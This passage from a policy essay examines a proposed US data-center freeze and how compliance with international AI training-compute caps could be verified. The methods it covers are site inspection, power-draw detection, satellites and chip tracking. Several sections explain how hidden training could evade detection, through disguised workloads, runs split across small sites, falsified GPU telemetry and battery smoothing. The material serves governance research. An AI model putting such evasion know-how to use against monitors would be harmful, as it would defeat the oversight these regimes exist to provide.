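The export ban in Sanders's bill is meant to prevent this. It would cut off nearly every foreign site from new American chips, including sites that American companies own. It is less clear how well the ban would cover chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships directly to a third country, since that depends on how far US jurisdiction reaches. The ban would also seriously harm allies and Nvidia, which could sell few chips at home or abroad, so it is one of the hardest parts of the bill to pass.

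Based on current figures, a short freeze on American data center construction wouldn't help China much, although President Trump and technology companies say that state rules on AI give China an advantage. Chinese developers lack good chips, and stopping American construction doesn't make Huawei produce more. Huawei's entire output for 2026, equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, is less than the 1.5 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 alone. Even if American developers added no computing capacity, China would need nearly two years of that output to match what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

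A freeze could help China in two other ways. Chinese developers could catch up through better methods while the leaders' compute stood still, although the leaders' methods would be improving too. Without an export ban, Nvidia could also sell China some of the millions of chips it couldn't sell at home. The Trump administration has already agreed to let China buy H200s. Sanders's bill would block such sales, which is stricter than current policy. The objection that a freeze would help China becomes much stronger if the freeze lasts into the 2030s, when Chinese factories may have overcome their shortages of memory and advanced chips.

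### Lost services

Bruce Blakeman, Hochul's Republican opponent in the election, said that New York's pause could stifle innovation and end up costing New Yorkers. A national freeze would hurt AI users first. Anthropic says that demand already exceeds its compute. If companies couldn't add capacity, they would have to raise prices, limit use, or divert chips from research and training.

More efficient methods would reduce the effect of these restrictions on users. The compute needed to run a model of a given quality has been falling about threefold a year, so a fixed set of chips could handle about three times as many requests each year as the year before, at today's quality. Users would lose the most if their demand grew faster than that, or if they wanted larger models that need more compute for each answer.

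People who want to slow training intend part of this effect, because a chip that a company moves to serving customers can't be used to train its next model. But a construction freeze limits only total computing capacity, and the company decides how to divide it. It might keep its largest training run and ration its users instead.

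## Checking that a compute cap is kept

A cap on training runs would directly limit how much computing a company puts into one model, but it is harder to check than a construction freeze. Satellites can photograph a new building but can't show what the chips inside are doing. Checking matters most in a treaty between rivals, because neither government will trust the other to comply.

Koopmanschap and Barten give inspectors three jobs: watching the sites that owners have declared, following new chips until they reach a declared site, and finding undeclared sites. Following new chips well makes undeclared sites easier to find, because if no new chip can go missing, inspectors have to search for these sites only once, at the start of the treaty. Watching declared sites is of little use on its own, since it covers only the chips that governments choose to show.

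Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight treaty proposals by purpose and found that the proposals focus mostly on declared sites. They expect the search for undeclared sites to fail first as caps get lower, because small sites look like ordinary buildings.

### Watching declared sites

Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty, to be led by the United States and China, with unusually detailed rules for declared sites. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility. Each country would also give the treaty's technical body a register of the chips' locations, types and serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and permission. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

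Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

Inspectors would have continuous access to these facilities, along with tamper-proof cameras and meters for power, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare what their chips were doing, and inspectors could rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. For a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the operator would also have to hand over the code and data in advance. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would then have to approve the run in writing.

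If the technical body can't be confident about what some of the hardware is doing, the operator has to switch it off, and inspectors check that it stays off. This rule makes the design usable with today's technology, because nobody yet has a reliable way to verify everything a GPU does, but confirming that a GPU has no power is fairly easy. The rule also gives owners a reason to cooperate, since a 1 GW site would lose about $21 million of GPU time each day it was off.

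Koopmanschap and Barten think these measures would be enough for declared sites, since in the worst case the authorities can cut the power to a whole facility from one point. They looked only at technical feasibility, but a government might be very reluctant to cut the power if its hospitals and companies depended on the AI running in that facility.

The closest precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. It has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals in place, according to Scher and colleagues. Seals work for uranium because misusing it means moving it. But a GPU can switch from serving users to training a model without anybody touching it, so inspectors have to monitor what the chips are running as well as the chips themselves.

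### How much of the work inspectors have to verify

Inspectors don't need to account for every hour of every chip. In the approach that Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call compute accounting, a data center only has to show that its unverified chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. The share it can leave unverified is

unverified share = cap ÷ FLOP the site could perform in the same period

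A 1 GW site can perform 5×10^27 FLOP in 100 days. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, it could leave up to 20% of its chip-hours unverified without leaving room for a hidden run above the cap. The share falls to 0.2% under a cap of 10^25 and to 0.02% under a cap of 10^24, or about half an hour of the whole site's computing. A low cap therefore requires almost perfect records from the largest sites, even though everybody knows where they are.

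Rerunning the work an operator has declared is the most direct way to check its records, but this requires a data center that both sides trust not to leak the operator's secrets. Scher and Thiergart say that would be difficult to achieve.

They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. Inspectors would let a group of, say, 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the rest of the site. The slow links would be fast enough to send text to users but too slow to exchange gradients, so the groups couldn't efficiently train one model together. A group of 128 H100s would perform only about 6×10^23 FLOP in 100 days, below even the 10^24 cap. The same number of the faster GPUs in GB200 servers would reach 1.6×10^24, so those groups would have to be smaller.

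This method doesn't require inspectors to know what the chips are calculating, which is a big advantage when the calculations are secret. But training methods like Google's DiLoCo need to exchange much less data, so a limit that looks strict today may not remain so.

Another option is to build meters into the chips that count clock cycles or other signs of activity, as O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. A large training run would be recognizable by the number of accelerators involved, their steady use near peak speed and the pattern of communication between them. Current chips can't do this securely enough. Scher and colleagues think it would take two to five years to develop versions that could withstand a competent government's covert attempts to defeat them.

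### What power readings can show

Inspectors can also install their own meter on a site's power supply, so they don't have to trust the operator's chips or software. The GPUs in a training run draw power in step, so the whole site's draw rises and falls about once a second. Chips that serve users don't draw power in step, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter for a whole facility could detect this rhythm. The rhythm drifts as GPUs and connections slow down or recover, so they adapted a sonar method that follows a signal as its frequency changes. On simulated five-minute power records, the method recognized at least 96% of the training runs, with false alarms on 1% of the records in which the site was mainly serving users. A simpler test for a fixed rhythm found 98% of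 runs when the rhythm was perfectly steady but only 23% when it drifted moderately.

The meter can be fairly ordinary, but it has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%.

A day has 288 five-minute periods, so with a false alarm rate of 1% per period, each site without a large training run would trigger about three alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the results from a whole day before flagging a site. This method flagged only 3 of 2,000 simulated sites without a large training run. At that rate, inspectors monitoring 1,325 such sites would have about two false alarms to investigate.

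Most of the eight methods tested for disguising a run barely reduced detection. The most effective one kept 13% of runs from being flagged within a day. In a small experiment, though, it needed 93% more compute to train an equally good model, so an operator using it would lose nearly half of its chips' useful compute.

These results all come from simulated data. Nobody has yet published a comparable test at a real facility, where power readings are usually confidential. Kimpson and colleagues based their simulation of training on published measurements, but had to construct the power pattern for serving users themselves.

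Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded its power draw 930 times, for five seconds each, while it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. From these recordings alone, they could tell training, serving users and other work apart with 97% accuracy, even for models that their software hadn't seen before. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power when the GPU adjusted the model's parameters.

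Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways to disguise training, which slowed it by 28–69%. Their improved detector caught at least 98% of the disguised runs. But the models had only 4 to 21 billion parameters and ran on a single GPU. The probe also has to be right beside the chip, and a 1 GW site has hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, looked for hidden training in the readings that GPUs already report, which requires no extra equipment. Their 152 test programs included 59 training runs disguised as something else. Accuracy averaged 98% but fell to 43% for the hardest disguise. The bigger problem is that the operator controls the software that reports these readings and could falsify them. The method is therefore useful for a company that wants to prove its honesty to a regulator, but weak between hostile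 governments.

### Where power readings fail

Some ordinary work makes power use rise and fall in regular cycles, much as training does. Processing large batches of text overnight may have this effect, and the circuits that manage a GPU's power can produce cycles of their own. Inspectors would have to learn what is normal at each site. Batteries installed to protect the grid from power swings can also smooth out the cycles that training produces, in which case inspectors need a meter between the batteries and the chips.

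Neither Kimpson and colleagues' simulation nor Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings covered reinforcement learning, which makes up a growing share of training. It probably looks a lot like serving users, since the chips mostly generate text.

The facility meter may also miss a run that uses only a small part of a site. In the simulations, training always accounted for at least a fifth of the power used for AI. At a 1 GW site, a fifth is about 200 MW, enough for 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. The simulations therefore provide little evidence about whether a meter would detect a run of 10^25 FLOP there.

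Recognizing that training took place does not show how much of it there was, which inspectors need to know if the treaty allows small runs. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that power readings alone put only a loose limit on the amount of hidden work. The energy a chip needs for one operation depends on how it does the calculation, so very different amounts of work can produce the same power record. They calculated from measurements on Nvidia A100 GPUs that, in the worst case, the record could be consistent with hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. (The figure can exceed 100% because chips are faster in some number formats than in others.) If inspectors could also rerun the declared work under matching conditions, the figure would fall to about 6%.

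At a 1 GW site, 6% of peak capacity over 100 days is about 9×10^26 FLOP, nearly as much as GPT-6 Astra's training took. This is only a rough guide, because the A100 dates from 2020 and newer chips may behave differently. It suggests that power readings, even with reruns, could just about support a cap of 10^27 FLOP at the largest sites, but not a much lower one.

### Finding undeclared sites

Satellites can find large undeclared data centers, mostly by their cooling equipment. The best public evidence on how small a site they can find is a 2025 test by Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, which Koopmanschap and Barten describe. His image classifier recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below 10 MW.

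The four sites it missed had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample therefore had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, and the real detection limit could be anywhere in that range. Four sites are also too few to show that small ones are invisible. A method that found half of all small sites would still miss all four about once in 16 tries. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10 MW figure rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

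Data centers are probably harder to spot below about 10 MW, because cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5–10 MW. A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs about 10 MW but fits into a building of about 2,000 square meters. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of them on such a small building looks odd. At 1 MW, a data center can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket. At 0.1 MW, it fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning.

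Scher and colleagues reach similar conclusions without relying on Clymer's test. They think sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and sites with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

Electricity records can supplement the images. Utilities can see that a data center, unlike an office or a shop, draws roughly the same power day and night. But aluminum smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10 GW, many of them as large as an AI data center. With a threshold of 10 MW, the records produce a list of candidates that inspectors can compare with images. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers exceed that size, so checking each one is feasible.

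Utility records are nearly useless for identifying a 0.1 MW data center, because millions of ordinary businesses in the United States use about as much electricity. Getting the records also requires the utility's cooperation, which a foreign government can refuse, and they don't cover power that a site generates itself.

All of these limits are for sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out if they are deliberately concealed.

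Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and staff interviews to work well for many kinds of rules, and arms control treaties have long relied on both. These methods help least with the smallest sites, which only a few people need to know about.

### Which caps the search can support

A 10 MW site can perform about 5×10^25 FLOP in 100 days with GB200 servers, or 3×10^25 with H100s. The table compares the proposed caps with this detection limit. It also gives the number of H100-equivalents needed to reach each cap in 100 days, and their share of the world's leading AI chips. The share uses Koopmanschap and Barten's count of 20.2 million chips and treats each chip as one H100.

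| Cap (FLOP) | Facility power, 100-day run | H100-equivalents | Share of the world's chips | Site this size visible to satellites? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0.2 MW | 200 | 0.001% | No |
| 10^25 | 2 MW | 2,000 | 0.01% | Probably not |
| 10^26 | 20 MW | 20,000 | 0.1% | Yes |
| 10^27 | 200 MW | 200,000 | 1% | Yes |

Monitoring power and cooling by satellite can't show that a cap of 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP is being kept, however good the images are. A site drawing just under 10 MW is too small for satellites to find reliably, but it could reach 10^24 FLOP in about two days and 10^25 in about three weeks.

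A cap of 10^27 is much easier to check. Even a run spread over 300 days would need 67 MW, several times the detection limit, and a single 10 MW site would take five and a half years to reach the cap. A cap of 10^26 falls in between, since a 300-day run would need only 7 MW.

These figures assume that the whole run takes place at one site. A developer could instead train one model across 25 sites of 8 MW each and reach 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, although satellites might miss all of them. Nobody has shown that training across sites works at this scale with slow connections, but companies have good commercial reasons to improve the methods. Epoch AI warns, as 404 Media reports, that data centers below 100 MW could add up to significant amounts of AI compute.

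Any exemption for small sites therefore gets riskier as multi-site training improves. Scher and Thiergart expect that large runs would normally happen in a few big data centers, but that a government breaking a treaty would prefer to spread the work out. They think inspectors may have to monitor sites with as few as 5,000 chips. Forty sites with 5,000 H100s each could reach 10^27 FLOP in 100 days.

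To try to deal with this, Scher and colleagues count chips as one cluster if the chips are in the same place, have connections faster than 25 Gbps, or are networked to do a job together. The speed test alone wouldn't have caught Google's DiLoCo run, which needed less than 5 Gbps. The third test would have, but inspectors can apply it only if they know that the sites are working together. The treaty also limits how much memory an unmonitored cluster can have, which makes it harder for many small clusters to train a large model together.

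### Tracking chips instead of buildings

Building size stops being a useful clue at low caps, but a run of 10^24 FLOP still needs about 200 H100s for 100 days, and those chips could be traced through their manufacture and sale. Scher and Thiergart would therefore rely mainly on tracking chips and search for data centers as a supplement. Splitting a run between sites doesn't help a developer evade a chip count, because a chip counts the same wherever it is.

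Inspectors have to count chips very accurately to enforce a compute cap, especially a low one. They can enforce a cap of 10^27 even if they lose track of almost 1% of the world's chips. For a cap of 10^25, they can lose track of only one chip in 10,000, and for 10^24, one in 100,000.

Existing chips are far from that standard. Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million chips, of which Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. About 1.1 million of the rest are in China, and 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of this remainder is traceable, but that around a million chips would still be unaccounted for. If these are as fast as H100s, they could perform about 5×10^27 FLOP in 100 days, five times the loosest cap. Even when inspectors know who owns a chip, they may not know which building it is in.

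Governments could track chips much better than Epoch AI, which uses only public information, because they can require owners to report their chips, search sales records and send police to investigate. Any chips they miss will also wear out, usually within a few years. But Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. After three years, a hidden stock of chips could train a model that would have needed 27 times as many chips at the start. This is one reason their proposed treaty also restricts research into better training methods, and that restriction would be its most controversial part.

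New chips are much easier to track because few companies can make them. TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and most AI chips come from only two or three of its plants. It also dominates the packaging step that joins processors to memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. Inspectors at a few dozen plants could count almost every new AI chip.

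The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would track each chip from the factory through testing, packaging and assembly until it reaches a declared facility. Any plant that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Countries outside the treaty would normally get neither chips nor the machines to make them. The treaty could also cap the number of chips produced each year, so that no country could build up a large stock and then withdraw.

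China is the main gap in this supply chain, since it is developing its own. Huawei's expected output for 2026 is more than four times what a run of 10^27 FLOP needs. Tracking therefore works only if China lets inspectors into its factories, which is why Scher and colleagues want China to lead the treaty. Inspectors there also couldn't rely on high-bandwidth memory to identify AI chips, the method Scher and colleagues suggest for current designs, because about half of Huawei's 2026 chips use slower memory.

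Existing export controls, which don't put inspectors in factories, have let many chips through. The Nvidia GPUs smuggled into China would be enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP but probably not 10^27. TSMC's production for Huawei was a larger leak, at nearly three million chip dies. Even at two dies per chip, that is several times as many chips as a run of 10^27 FLOP would need.
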